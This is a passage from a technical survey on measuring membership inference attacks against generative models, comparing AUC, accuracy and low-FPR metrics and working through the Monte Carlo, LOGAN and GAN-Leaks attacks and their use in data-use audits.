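### AUCs at or below 0.5

An AUC slightly below 0.5 is often noise. *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.4509 and 0.4415 for synthetic patient records with 5 and 10 features, and interprets them as a sign that members and non-members are nearly indistinguishable. That interpretation would be reasonable if the test used 100 members and 100 non-members, since 0.4415 would then be 1.4 standard errors below chance. With 1,000 of each, it would be 4.5 standard errors below, and the attack would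 be tending to score non-members higher than members. The near-zero membership advantage (TPR minus FPR) in the same experiment doesn't distinguish between these cases, because an attack that ranks the groups backwards also gains no advantage by flagging its top-scored records.

An AUC well below 0.5 can have several causes:

- The researcher may have used the distance itself as the score, instead of its negative.
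- The non-members may come from a source that the model finds easier, as probably happened with the Flickr photographs in the test set of Qi and colleagues.
- The developer may have deleted generated samples that were too close to training records, which leaves unusual gaps around the members.

In the last case the leak is real, and an attacker who reverses the score gets an AUC of one minus the original. But the attacker has to use other records to decide whether to reverse the score, because reversing it whenever the AUC is below 0.5 would make useless attacks look slightly informative.

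Even an AUC of exactly 0.5 doesn't prove that a score is useless. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with standard deviation $a$ for members and $b$ for non-members, and the members' mean is higher by $\Delta$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\big(\Delta / \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}\,\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Equal means always give 0.5, even if the members' scores are twice as spread out. In that case very high and very low scores both point to membership, and an attack that used the distance from the common mean as its score would have an AUC of 0.70. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give formulas for both kinds of score.

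### Accuracy in the early papers

The early papers on generative models mostly report something they call accuracy, but they calculate it in different ways.

| Measure | Records scored | What it counts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accuracy, Hilprecht and colleagues | 100 members and 100 non-members | Share of members among the 100 top-scored records | 50% |
| Set accuracy, Hilprecht and colleagues | The same, in two known groups | How often the attack picks the right group | 50% |
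| Accuracy in LOGAN | The whole dataset, about 10% of it members | Share of members among the top-scored records, taking as many as the training set holds | About 10% |

To compute single accuracy, Hilprecht and colleagues score $M$ members and $M$ non-members and label the $M$ highest-scoring records as members. Because the groups are equal in size, the result is ordinary accuracy at one threshold. The 75% in the eight-record example is a single accuracy with $M = 4$.

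For set accuracy, the attack again takes the $M$ top-scored records, then chooses the group that supplied more of them, or picks at random if the groups tie. Set accuracy is the fraction of correct choices over repeated trials with fresh records. The Monte Carlo attack on an autoencoder trained on 10% of a digit dataset used the same scores for both measures and had a single accuracy of 59.93% and a set accuracy of 99.75%.

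Arithmetic explains most of that gap. The attack picks the right group if more than 50 of the top 100 records are members. That number averages 60 and, for independent records, has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it stays above 50 more than 99% of the time. The same calculation predicts a set accuracy of about 59% when single accuracy is 50.79%. Hilprecht and colleagues measured 57.5%, with an error of 3.24 points, in the experiment with that single accuracy. Set accuracy therefore depends heavily on group size, and it can be near 100% even when the evidence about each person is very weak.

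In LOGAN, Hayes and colleagues score every record in the dataset and label the n highest-scoring records as members, where n is the known size of the training set. The training set is usually a random 10% of the data, so guessing finds about 10% of the members. (In one experiment on faces, the training set holds the ten people with the most photographs, and guessing finds about 12.2%.) Their basic black-box attack found 40% of the members of a GAN's training set of 1,323 faces. Of the 1,323 records it labeled as members, about 529 were correct and 794 were false alarms, which gives a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 6.7%.

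This 40% is probably a stronger result than the 60% of the Monte Carlo attack, although the two attacks also targeted different models and data. If the scores of members and non-members were normal with equal spread, the LOGAN attack would have a single accuracy of about 73% on a balanced test and an AUC of about 0.81. The weakest white-box result in LOGAN, 19% against a GAN called BEGAN on small colour photographs, would correspond to a single accuracy of about 59%. Hayes and colleagues describe that result as only nine points better than guessing.

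These conversions depend on the assumed distribution of the scores, because each accuracy corresponds to only one point on the ROC curve. A reliable comparison requires the full curve or the scores themselves.

More recent work on diffusion models often reports an attack success rate (ASR). *DIME* (2026), which describes an attack on diffusion models, defines it as the best balanced accuracy over all thresholds:

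$$\mathrm{ASR} = \max_{\tau}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{TPR}(\tau) + 1 - \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\big)$$

The maximum is 75% in the eight-record example. It is biased upward because the threshold is chosen on the same test records used to measure it.

### The objection to averaging over thresholds

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that neither accuracy nor AUC measures what matters for privacy. An attacker who wants to expose someone needs a positive answer that is very likely to be right, and can ignore everyone for whom the attack is unsure. The useful part of the ROC curve is therefore its far left, where false positives are rare. The AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates at which the attack wrongly flags most non-members. For an attack near chance, the right half of the plot contributes about three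 quarters of the area.

The loss attack on classifiers flags the records with the lowest prediction loss as members. In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on 25,000 pictures and another 25,000 were held out. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss were members, although the attack ranks these as the most likely to be members. Up to an FPR of 20%, the attack found no more members than guessing would have, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found none.

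The attack's success came from the other end of the ranking, where the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. This is probably because the classifier has almost no loss on many easy pictures, whether or not it trained on them, but rarely has a very high loss on a picture it trained on. The attack could therefore show some people that the model had not used their data, which does little harm to their privacy.

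Carlini and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. They give its AUC as about 51%, but counting member/non-member pairs gives 50.05%, which strengthens their point. In a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, that AUC would be about an eighth of a standard error above chance, even though the attack would identify ten members with certainty.

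"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs below 1% occupy only the leftmost hundredth of the plot. On logarithmic axes, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, and random guessing still appears as a straight diagonal.

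### Two attacks with an AUC of 0.6

The size of the problem is easier to see with two hypothetical attacks that have the same AUC. The first identifies 20% of members with certainty and assigns random scores to all other records. Its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second gives everyone a normally distributed score and shifts the members' scores up by 0.36 standard deviations. Its AUC is $\Phi(0.36/\sqrt{2})$, which is also 0.60. For the second attack, the TPR at a false-positive rate $\alpha$ is

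$$\mathrm{TPR}(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + 0.36\big)$$

| FPR | TPR, certain about 20% of members | TPR, small shift for every member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 64% |

With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows ten false alarms. At that rate, the first attack would find about 2,008 members and the second about 32. The second attack finds more members than the first only at high false-positive rates, where its answers would be of little use against an individual.

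Real attacks can differ almost as much. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski et al., 2026) compared white-box attacks on image classifiers. Against one network trained on 100 classes of small photographs, the paper's own attack had an AUC of 0.653 and a TPR of 30.5% at an FPR of 1%. An older attack based on gradients had a higher AUC, 0.675, but a TPR of only 1.6% at the same FPR. Finding 30.5% of members at that FPR and then guessing on the rest would give an AUC of about 0.65, so the new attack behaves much like the first hypothetical one. Someone choosing by AUC would pick the older attack, which finds about a twentieth as many members at that FPR.

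### Averages over people

Measuring an attack at a low FPR avoids averaging over thresholds, but it still averages over records. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 diagnostic models for each of several medical datasets, training each model on a random subset of patients. They computed an AUC for every record by comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it. When they pooled all records, the AUCs were close to chance. But each dataset had a small group of patients with very high individual AUCs, and for one large model trained on skin images, about one patient in ten had an AUC of at least 0.95.

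Values that high can't be due to chance. With about 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the standard error at an AUC of 0.5 is 0.04, so the highest AUC among 10,000 unaffected records would be around 0.66. Lower values need more caution, especially since Knolle and colleagues give each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records.

Pooling can also distort the TPR at a low FPR. Jälkö and colleagues prove that a pooled test's FPR is the average of the individual records' FPRs, which can differ widely. A nominal 1% may mean almost no false positives for most records and many for a few. In their experiments on classifiers, pooling raw scores gave a higher TPR than averaging the records' own TPRs at that FPR. They fix this by standardising each record's score with its mean and standard deviation across models trained without the record, which requires enough extra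 models to estimate both.

Researchers have found a second bias in AUCs computed by retraining. The training sets usually come from the same limited pool, so they overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. If each training set uses half the pool, the variance from the choice of data falls by about half. If the choice of data were the only source of variation, a true AUC of 0.60 would be measured as about 0.64.

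### Reasons to keep reporting AUC

The objection of Carlini and colleagues is convincing when the threat is an accusation about one person. AUC still has some advantages, and the most practical is that a small test can estimate it. With 100 non-members, the lowest nonzero FPR a researcher can observe is 1%, or one false alarm, and even a threshold that flags none of them could have a true FPR of up to about 3%. AUC uses every pair of records, so the same test gives it a standard error of only 0.04. Jälkö and colleagues expect an AUC calculated from fitted normal distributions to be more stable than TPR at a low FPR, although they note that it may miss leaks that occur with low probability.

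The AUC can also be computed without deciding which errors matter. *Res-MIA* (2026), which attacks models that several parties train together, uses it as the main measure because the threshold may vary between deployments. Reporting the AUC also makes new papers easier to compare with older work, since many results on GANs are available only as AUCs.

A small shift in members' scores can also matter when the question is about a whole dataset. The attack that shifts each member's score by 0.36 standard deviations finds almost nobody at an FPR of 0.1%, where its TPR is 0.3%. But given 100 members in one group and 100 non-members in another, comparing the groups' average scores would identify the member group about 99.5% of the time. This makes the attack strong for a regulator checking a suspect dataset, and its AUC of 0.6 is a better guide to its value for that purpose than its TPR.

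The best measure therefore depends on the use. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends TPR at a low FPR for audits in which a false accusation is especially harmful. For copyright searches or dataset cleaning, in which missing a member is worse, it recommends the share of non-members that the attack rules out while missing very few members. The loss attack that Carlini and colleagues criticise might do well on that measure. Balanced accuracy is for cases where both errors are about equally bad.

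### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers report AUC together with at least one measure at a low FPR, but they disagree about which is primary. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, summarise their main result as an AUC below 0.7. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, use TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1% as their main measure. Taub and colleagues treat AUC as supplementary and choose their attack's settings by partial AUC, the area under only the left part of the curve:

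$$\mathrm{pAUC}(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{TPR}\; d\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Raw partial AUC values are hard to interpret because, with $\alpha$ at 1%, a perfect attack scores 0.01 and random guessing scores 0.00005. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the average TPR over false positive rates from 0 to $\alpha$. For the two attacks that Taub and colleagues ran on the same network, these averages are 17% and 0.85%, against 0.5% for guessing. Partial AUC is less sensitive than a single TPR to where the threshold falls, but it still depends on the few highest-scoring non-members.

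The size of the test set limits how low an FPR can be measured reliably. Taub and colleagues had 10,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed ten false alarms, and they consider anything lower unstable. Even with ten, the true FPR at that threshold could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. Thaker and colleagues had only 1,000 validation records for each class of images, and left out the results at 0.1% FPR for those tests as not meaningful. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting TPR at 0.1% and 1% FPR alongside AUC, but only when there are enough records for a reliable estimate.

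Studies of generative models often have too few non-members to measure the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR). *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* reports AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 10%. Its smaller dataset has about 1,000 patients, only some of whom are non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% would allow less than one false alarm. But 10% is within the range of 3% to 40% that Carlini and colleagues consider too high to be practically meaningful. A hospital with a few hundred held-out patients can likewise measure the average leak fairly well, but it can't rule out an attack that identifies a few patients with near certainty.

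Even when the FPR is low, most flagged records may be non-members, because real attackers may face a much larger share of non-members than a balanced test contains, as *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out. Publishing the raw scores and membership labels, where privacy allows, would let readers calculate the measure that suits their case.

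## The Monte Carlo attack, which counts generated samples near a record

If a generator has memorised some of its training records, its samples should land close to those records more often than to other records of the same kind. The attack that Hilprecht and colleagues published in 2019 counts these close samples. To score a record $x$, the attacker works through four steps:

1. Draw $n$ samples $g_1, \dots, g_n$ from the target model.
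2. Measure the distance $d(x, g_i)$ from the record to each sample.
3. Choose a radius $\epsilon$.
4. Take the share of samples within the radius as the membership score.

$$s_{\text{count}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x, g_i) \leq \epsilon\big]$$

The radius is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy. If 30 of a million samples fall within this radius of $x$, the score is 0.00003, which estimates the probability that the model's next sample will land that close to $x$. The attack takes its name from Monte Carlo integration, the statistical term for this kind of estimate.

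A second version gives more weight to the closest samples:

$$s_{\text{log}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x, g_i) \leq \epsilon\big]\, \log d(x, g_i)$$

In practice the attacker adds a small constant to the distance, so that the logarithm stays finite when a sample copies the record exactly.

This version works only if the distances inside the radius are below 1. A distance above 1 has a positive logarithm, so the minus sign makes that nearby sample count against membership. Suppose the radius is 5, record A has samples at distances 2 and 3, and record B has none nearby. A scores $-1.79/n$ and B scores 0, so the attack ranks B as the likelier member. Dividing every distance by 10 raises A's score to $2.81/n$ and corrects the order. The divisor still matters because dividing by $c$ adds $\log c$ for every sample inside the radius. With a very large divisor, the log version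 ranks records almost entirely by the number of samples inside the radius.

### Measuring the distance between two images

Both versions need a distance that puts a memorised copy closer to the original than an unrelated picture. Raw pixel distance often fails to do this. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, shifted small photographs by a few pixels and looked for the nearest training photograph. In their examples, a two-pixel shift hardly changed how a picture looked but made a different photograph the nearest.

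Hilprecht and colleagues tried three alternatives, each of which turns an image into a shorter list of numbers and takes the Euclidean distance between the lists:

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** describes each image by its position along 40 principal components, which keeps the overall shape and drops fine detail.
- **Histogram of oriented gradients (HOG)** divides the image into cells and counts the directions in which brightness changes within each cell.
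- **A color histogram** counts how many pixels have each intensity of red, green and blue. It ignores where the colors are, so two very different pictures can be at distance zero. It is no use for grayscale digits.

An attacker can compute the principal components without any real data. When Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues ran the attack on generated intensive-care data in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026), they computed 40 components from the synthetic records.

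A distance that suits images may not suit other data. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) describes a failed Monte Carlo attack on MuseGAN, which generates music as a grid of notes over time. The paper attributes the failure to Euclidean distance. Most of the grid is empty, so moving a melody slightly can put its notes in different cells and make two similar passages look far apart. The failure therefore doesn't show that MuseGAN keeps its training data private. The paper suggests trying a distance based on musical tones.

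### Choosing the radius

Hilprecht and colleagues tested two rules for the radius. The percentile rule pools the distances between all tested records and all samples, and sets the radius at a low percentile such as 0.1%. The median rule finds each record's distance to its nearest sample and takes the median of those distances over the $2M$ tested records:

$$\epsilon = \operatorname*{median}_{1 \leq i \leq 2M}\Big(\min_{1 \leq j \leq n} d(x_i, g_j)\Big)$$

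The median rule usually gives a much smaller radius. With 200 records and a million samples, there are 200 million distances. The 0.1% rule therefore puts an average of 1,000 samples within the radius of each record, whereas the median rule leaves half the records with none.

The table gives the set accuracy of the counting version against a VAE and a GAN trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

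| Radius rule | VAE, PCA | VAE, HOG | GAN, PCA | GAN, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.75% | 83.50% | 74.84% | 63.76% |
| 0.01% percentile | 91.75% | 82.25% | 71.94% | 66.11% |
| 0.1% percentile | 95.50% | 71.75% | 59.68% | 62.08% |
| 1% percentile | 58.50% | 54.00% | 51.61% | 59.73% |

The median rule leads in three of the four columns, and its deficit in the other is well within the error of three to four points on the GAN figures. The log version gave similar results, so ignoring distant samples seems to matter more than how the attack weights the close ones.

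A small radius needs many samples. The 1% rule stopped improving at about 10,000 samples, while the 0.1% rule was still improving at a million. Even with a million samples, a new batch could easily reverse the median rule's answer for a record that has a 50% chance of having any sample inside the radius, because the expected number inside is only about 0.7. Raising the number of samples to ten million made no visible difference to accuracy on single records (59.80% against 59.93%), although the larger run had only 20 trials and an error of 3.5 points. With a million samples, an attack took about seven minutes on a rented machine and cost roughly ten cents.

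The median rule also has a practical drawback because the radius for one record depends on which other records the attacker is testing. In a pool of 200 records with 20 members, about 100 records would still get a positive score, and at least 80 of those would be non-members. Zhumagambetov and colleagues used the same rule and then labeled the records with the top half of scores as members. They concede that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the proportion of members, but they keep the assumption as a worst case for whoever publishes the data.

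### The failure of kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation is the textbook way to estimate how likely a model is to produce something like $x$. It places a smooth bump on every sample and adds up their heights at $x$:

$$s_{\text{KDE}}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - g_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $K$ is usually a Gaussian kernel, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the kernel's width. Hilprecht and colleagues tried this density estimate as a membership score and found it no better than guessing.

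Theis and colleagues had already shown that such estimates are unreliable for images. Even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, an accurate estimate would need an infeasible number of samples. They also built a trivial model of MNIST that could output only 10,000 cluster averages. Its samples scored 313 on the usual kernel density test, higher than the 243 for real digits.

Every sample contributes to the kernel sum, so with a wide bandwidth, thousands of vaguely similar samples can outweigh one near copy. The score then mostly measures how common that kind of digit is. As the bandwidth narrows, the closest sample dominates the sum, until the attack ranks records by distance to their nearest sample. The poor result therefore probably came from the bandwidth or the choice of distance, since a narrow enough kernel would behave much like the median rule.

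### The eight records under the median rule

In the scoring example, the members were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 from their nearest samples, and the non-members were 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from theirs. The median rule sets the radius to the median of these eight distances, which is 0.55. The records at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 each have at least one sample within that radius, so they score above zero. The other four score zero.

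The attack labels the four records with a positive score as members, so its single accuracy is again 75%. Having more than one sample nearby doesn't change a record's label, so flagging every record whose nearest sample is closer than 0.55 would produce the same labels. For this decision, the Monte Carlo attack is therefore a threshold on nearest-sample distance. The log version also gives the same labels if the radius is below 1.

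The AUC depends on the counts, including any ties. Suppose the counts put the four close records in the same order as their distances. The member at 0.9 now ties at zero with the non-members at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each tie counts as half a pair, so this member contributes 1.5 pairs instead of 1 under the distance ranking. The AUC rises from 11/16 (0.69) to 11.5/16 (0.72). The ties help here because distance had ranked this member below two of the three non-members. If distance still separated members from non-members among the far records, the ties would discard that information and lower the AUC.

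More generally, let $a$ be the single accuracy and $q$ the chance that a member with a positive score outscores a non-member with a positive score. Under the median rule,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = a^2 + a(1-a)\left(q + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the counts carry no further information, $q$ is 1/2 and the AUC equals the single accuracy.

When the attack is near chance, about a quarter of all member–non-member pairs tie at zero. Standard software counts each tie as half when computing the AUC, but the formula that Zhumagambetov and colleagues print gives ties no credit. With that formula, a useless score would have an AUC of about 0.375 instead of 0.5.

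### Results on digits, clothes and photographs

The main experiments used 10% training subsets, 100 members and 100 non-members per trial, a million generated samples and the median rule. For MNIST, Hilprecht and colleagues trained on ten subsets and ran ten trials on each.

With the PCA distance, the 75% set accuracy against the digit GAN corresponds to a single-record accuracy of about 52% if the records are independent. The measured single-record accuracy against the autoencoder was 60%. On Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothes), the attack on the GAN reached 51.6% for single records and 70% for sets. On CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), single-record accuracy was 51% to 52%.

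Hilprecht and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR-10 result to poor samples, since an attack that counts only very close samples needs a generator that can produce them. The discriminator attack from LOGAN did better on CIFAR-10 but was near chance on MNIST. They conclude that GANs leak less than autoencoders and recommend them partly for that reason. The evidence that GANs leak less is limited, because a GAN that had memorised its data but rarely generated samples close to it would also appear to leak little on this test.

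The paper reports accuracy rather than AUC. For the digit autoencoder, the formula above gives an AUC between 0.48 and 0.72, or 0.60 if the counts add nothing. Some later papers do report AUC. For example, Zhumagambetov and colleagues report AUCs at chance level for generators trained on more than 500 records, and *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compares the counting version with other attacks by AUC. Other papers still use the original accuracy tests, including *Generative Models with Information-Theoretic Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2022).

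More training data and more dropout made the attack on the digit autoencoder much weaker. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, and the keep rate is the share left on.

| Training data | Keep rate | Single accuracy | Set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of digits | 90% | 59.93% | 99.75% |
| 20% of digits | 90% | 57.05% | 94.75% |
| 40% of digits | 90% | 50.79% | 57.50% |
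| 10% of digits | 70% | 53.17% | 78.50% |
| 10% of digits | 50% | 51.45% | 64.75% |

The model with the near-chance result at 40% still leaked membership information. The same paper's reconstruction attack, which uses the whole autoencoder, had a set accuracy of 98.5% on it. Stronger dropout weakened both attacks, so it probably reduced memorisation, but it also made the generated digits blurrier.

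### Set membership inference as a regulator's audit

The set version comes from a concern about enforcement. Hilprecht and colleagues cite a DeepMind project that used British National Health Service records on an inappropriate legal basis. A regulator who suspects something similar would take a sample from the suspect dataset and an equally large sample of records that the developer did not use. In the set test, the regulator then chooses the group with the higher median score. Repeating this with other random samples shows whether the answer is stable. Hu and colleagues note that another team proposed essentially the same task, called "co-membership inference", with an attack that has to train new networks for each set of inputs.

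The regulator does not need to know what else is in the training set; in the digit experiments, the 100 members in each trial came from 6,000 training images. But the published accuracies assume that the developer used every record in the suspect sample. If the developer had used only half of them, the expected number of suspect records in the top 100 would fall from 60 to about 55, and the set accuracy would fall from nearly 100% to about 92%.

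A harder problem is that the procedure always chooses one of the two groups. If the developer used neither, and the groups are otherwise alike, it picks the suspect group half the time. Repeating the test would reveal the inconsistency, but it would not help if the groups came from different sources, because the regulator could then get the same wrong answer every time.

Newer audits can conclude that a developer's use of a dataset is not proven. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, accept that a developer used a dataset only if its average membership score is significantly higher, at the 1% level, than that of known non-members. For three of their four models, no attack on single recordings had an AUC above about 0.55, yet 300 to 900 recordings were enough for a positive finding. The fourth model, trained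 on a much smaller collection, needed only 20. The attacks use the model's prediction errors or likelihoods, so a regulator with only generated samples could not run them. The test also assumes that the dataset and the known non-members come from the same distribution.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference cannot prove that a large commercial model was trained on a particular dataset. Convincing evidence requires a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that a model trained without the suspect data would give the same result. Measuring that rate requires training such models, which an outsider cannot do without the developer's data and methods. Testing the existing model on other data it wasn't trained on is not a substitute, because the model may behave unusually on the suspect data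 for reasons other than having trained on it. Unpublished drafts are not a safe comparison either. A model that never saw the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to their text than to a draft with a different name for the hero, because so many web pages discuss Harry Potter.

This objection is convincing for models that only their developers could afford to train. It is weaker for a small hospital generator, because a regulator who has the remaining data and the training code could retrain it many times without the suspect records. A regulator who can inspect training data could also use the attack only to decide where to look.

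An attack that correctly detects training data may still flag the wrong records. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and they describe how an accused developer could use this to discredit an auditor in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) also concludes that a positive score cannot prove that one exact record was used. The Monte Carlo attack is especially vulnerable to this problem because it counts samples near a record. If a non-member is at distance $r$ from a member, every sample within $\epsilon$ of the member is within $\epsilon + r$ of the non-member, so near copies get similar scores.

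Suitable comparison records are also hard to find. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, create them by having a different type of image generator paraphrase the suspect images. They then pass the suspect images through the same generator's autoencoder, so both groups carry similar traces of processing. They use the two groups to estimate what fraction of the suspect set the developer used, with an average error of about 0.06 for one large model. They do not test the case where the developer used none of the set, the case that matters most to an innocent developer.

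The processing step matters because real and synthetic records are easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to training. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 98.6% accuracy for a music audit. But the members were existing tracks from music datasets, while the non-members came from another music generator, so the audit may partly detect whether a track is synthetic.

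Zhang and colleagues propose that a data owner pick one identifier at random from a large set, hide it in the data before publishing, and later compare its membership score under the model with the scores of the unused identifiers. If the owner chose from 1,000 identifiers and the hidden one ranks in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, provided that the hidden identifier did not influence anything else in the training data. The owner has to hide the identifier before the developer collects the data, so the method cannot help with a dataset that is already in use.

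## Black-box attacks by nearest generated sample, and calibration with a reference model

The black-box attacks in GAN-Leaks, by Chen and colleagues, score a record by its distance to the closest output the attacker can find by drawing random samples or searching over latent codes. Unlike the Monte Carlo attack, they need no radius.

Both versions assume that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it:

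$$P(m = 1 \mid x, \theta) \propto P_G(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and $P_G$ is the distribution of the generator's output. Chen and colleagues justify the proportionality by noting that training makes the generator's output resemble the training data. It can't hold literally, because a density, unlike a probability, has no upper limit, but the attack only has to put the records in the right order.

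### From a density estimate to one distance

Chen and colleagues estimate $P_G(x \mid \theta)$ with a Parzen window, which is another name for kernel density estimation:

$$P_G(x \mid \theta) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\big(-L(x, G(z_i))\big)$$

where $L$ is a distance and $G(z_1), \dots, G(z_k)$ are generated samples. They then keep only the largest term, which belongs to the nearest sample. The resulting score is

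$$s(x) = -\min_{1 \leq i \leq k} L(x, G(z_i))$$

In most experiments $k$ is 20,000, the size of the largest set of training faces. In the full black-box version, $L$ is the squared difference between pixel values. Pixel distance works poorly on shifted images, but this matters less for CelebA because its faces are already aligned by landmarks such as the eyes.

The units of $L$ act like the kernel's bandwidth, so they determine whether the nearest sample dominates the sum. Suppose the three closest samples are at distances 100, 110 and 120. Each kernel term is then about 22,000 times smaller than the one before. A 64 by 64 color image has 12,288 values, and averaging the squared differences over them instead of summing them would turn those distances into 0.0081, 0.0090 and 0.0098. The three terms would then be within 0.2% of each other. The nearest distance could still be a good score then,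 but not because it approximates the density. Chen and colleagues report that including more terms made almost no difference.

### Where the assumption fails

This attack can miss members when the generator drops modes or produces poor samples. VAEGAN, a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN, made the least realistic faces of the four generators tested, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 53 against 15 for PGGAN (lower is better). The full black-box attack on VAEGAN had an AUC of only 0.51. When the attacker had the generator's weights, the AUC was 0.63, the highest of the four. VAEGAN had retained information about its training faces, but comparing a face with the nearest of 20,000 generated samples barely revealed it.

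The assumption also fails for records that are typical of the whole population. Any face generator will produce something close to a plain, front-facing portrait, whether or not that portrait was in its training set. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* with a generator whose output peaks at one value. The peak could come from a memorised record or from a real concentration of people at that value, and an attacker can't tell which from the samples alone. Rare records have the opposite problem. They look safe because they are far from most samples, even if the generator has overfitted to them, and van Breugel and colleagues warn that they may belong to underrepresented groups.

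The ranking can also change with how the data is recorded. Suppose one patient's hospital bill is \$100 and the nearest generated bill is \$110, while another's is \$10,000 and the nearest is \$10,100. The first patient is closer to a generated sample in dollars, but the second is closer on a logarithmic scale, because the generated bill differs by 1% for the second patient and 10% for the first.

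Some kinds of memorisation don't produce samples close to the training data. Theis and colleagues point out that a model that stores transformed copies of its training images would pass a nearest-neighbour test for overfitting. Noisy copies cause a similar problem, which *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) measured in a simulation. The simulation used 500 training records with 40 normally distributed features, and 500 synthetic records. On average, half of the synthetic records were fresh draws from the population, and the rest were training records with added noise.

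When the noise was small, the nearest-distance attack had an AUC of about 0.69. Each synthetic record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a copy of a given member, so about 39% of members have at least one copy. An attack that recognises those members and guesses on everyone else has nearly the same AUC, 0.70. As the noise grew, the AUC of the nearest-distance attack fell towards 0.5. With noise as large as the natural spread of each feature, a copy is typically about 6.3 units from its original, roughly as far as the nearest unrelated sample.

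### Searching over latent codes

The partial black-box attack looks for the latent code whose output is closest to the record:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z L(x, G(z)), \qquad s(x) = -L(x, G(z^*))$$

Chen and colleagues search without gradients, using Powell's conjugate direction method, which needs only the distances themselves:

1. Start from one latent code and a list of directions, one for each number in the code.
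2. Move along one direction, generating images on the way, and stop where the distance to $x$ is smallest. Repeat for every other direction.
3. Draw a line from where this round started to where it ended, and put that direction in the list in place of an old one.
4. Run another round, up to a maximum of ten.

The new direction in step 3 helps when the best route changes several numbers at once, because changing them one at a time would take a zigzag path towards the same point.

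PGGAN's latent code has 512 numbers, so if this search tries ten images to adjust each one, ten rounds need about 51,000 images for a single record. The full black-box attack can reuse the same 20,000 samples for every record. Limiting how many images each user can generate would therefore make the search much slower, though the model would still leak membership information.

For faces, the search uses a distance with three parts:

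$$L(x, G(z)) = \|x - G(z)\|^2 + 0.2\, L_{\text{lpips}}(x, G(z)) + 0.001\,\big(\|z\|^2 - d\big)^2$$

The middle term, LPIPS, compares the two images using features from a trained neural network, and captures realistic detail that pixel differences miss. The last term penalises codes whose squared length is far from $d$, the number of entries in $z$, because random codes have a squared length close to $d$. With 512 entries, the penalty averages about 1 for a random code but is 262 for a code of all zeros. Without this penalty, the search could return a code that the generator would almost never receive in normal use.

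Even with the penalty, the search mostly tests whether the generator can produce something like $x$, rather than how often it would, which differs slightly from the original assumption. This helps detect members that the generator seldom reproduces, but it could also hurt the attack because the search finds closer matches for non-members too. If a generator could reproduce any face exactly, every record would have a distance near zero.

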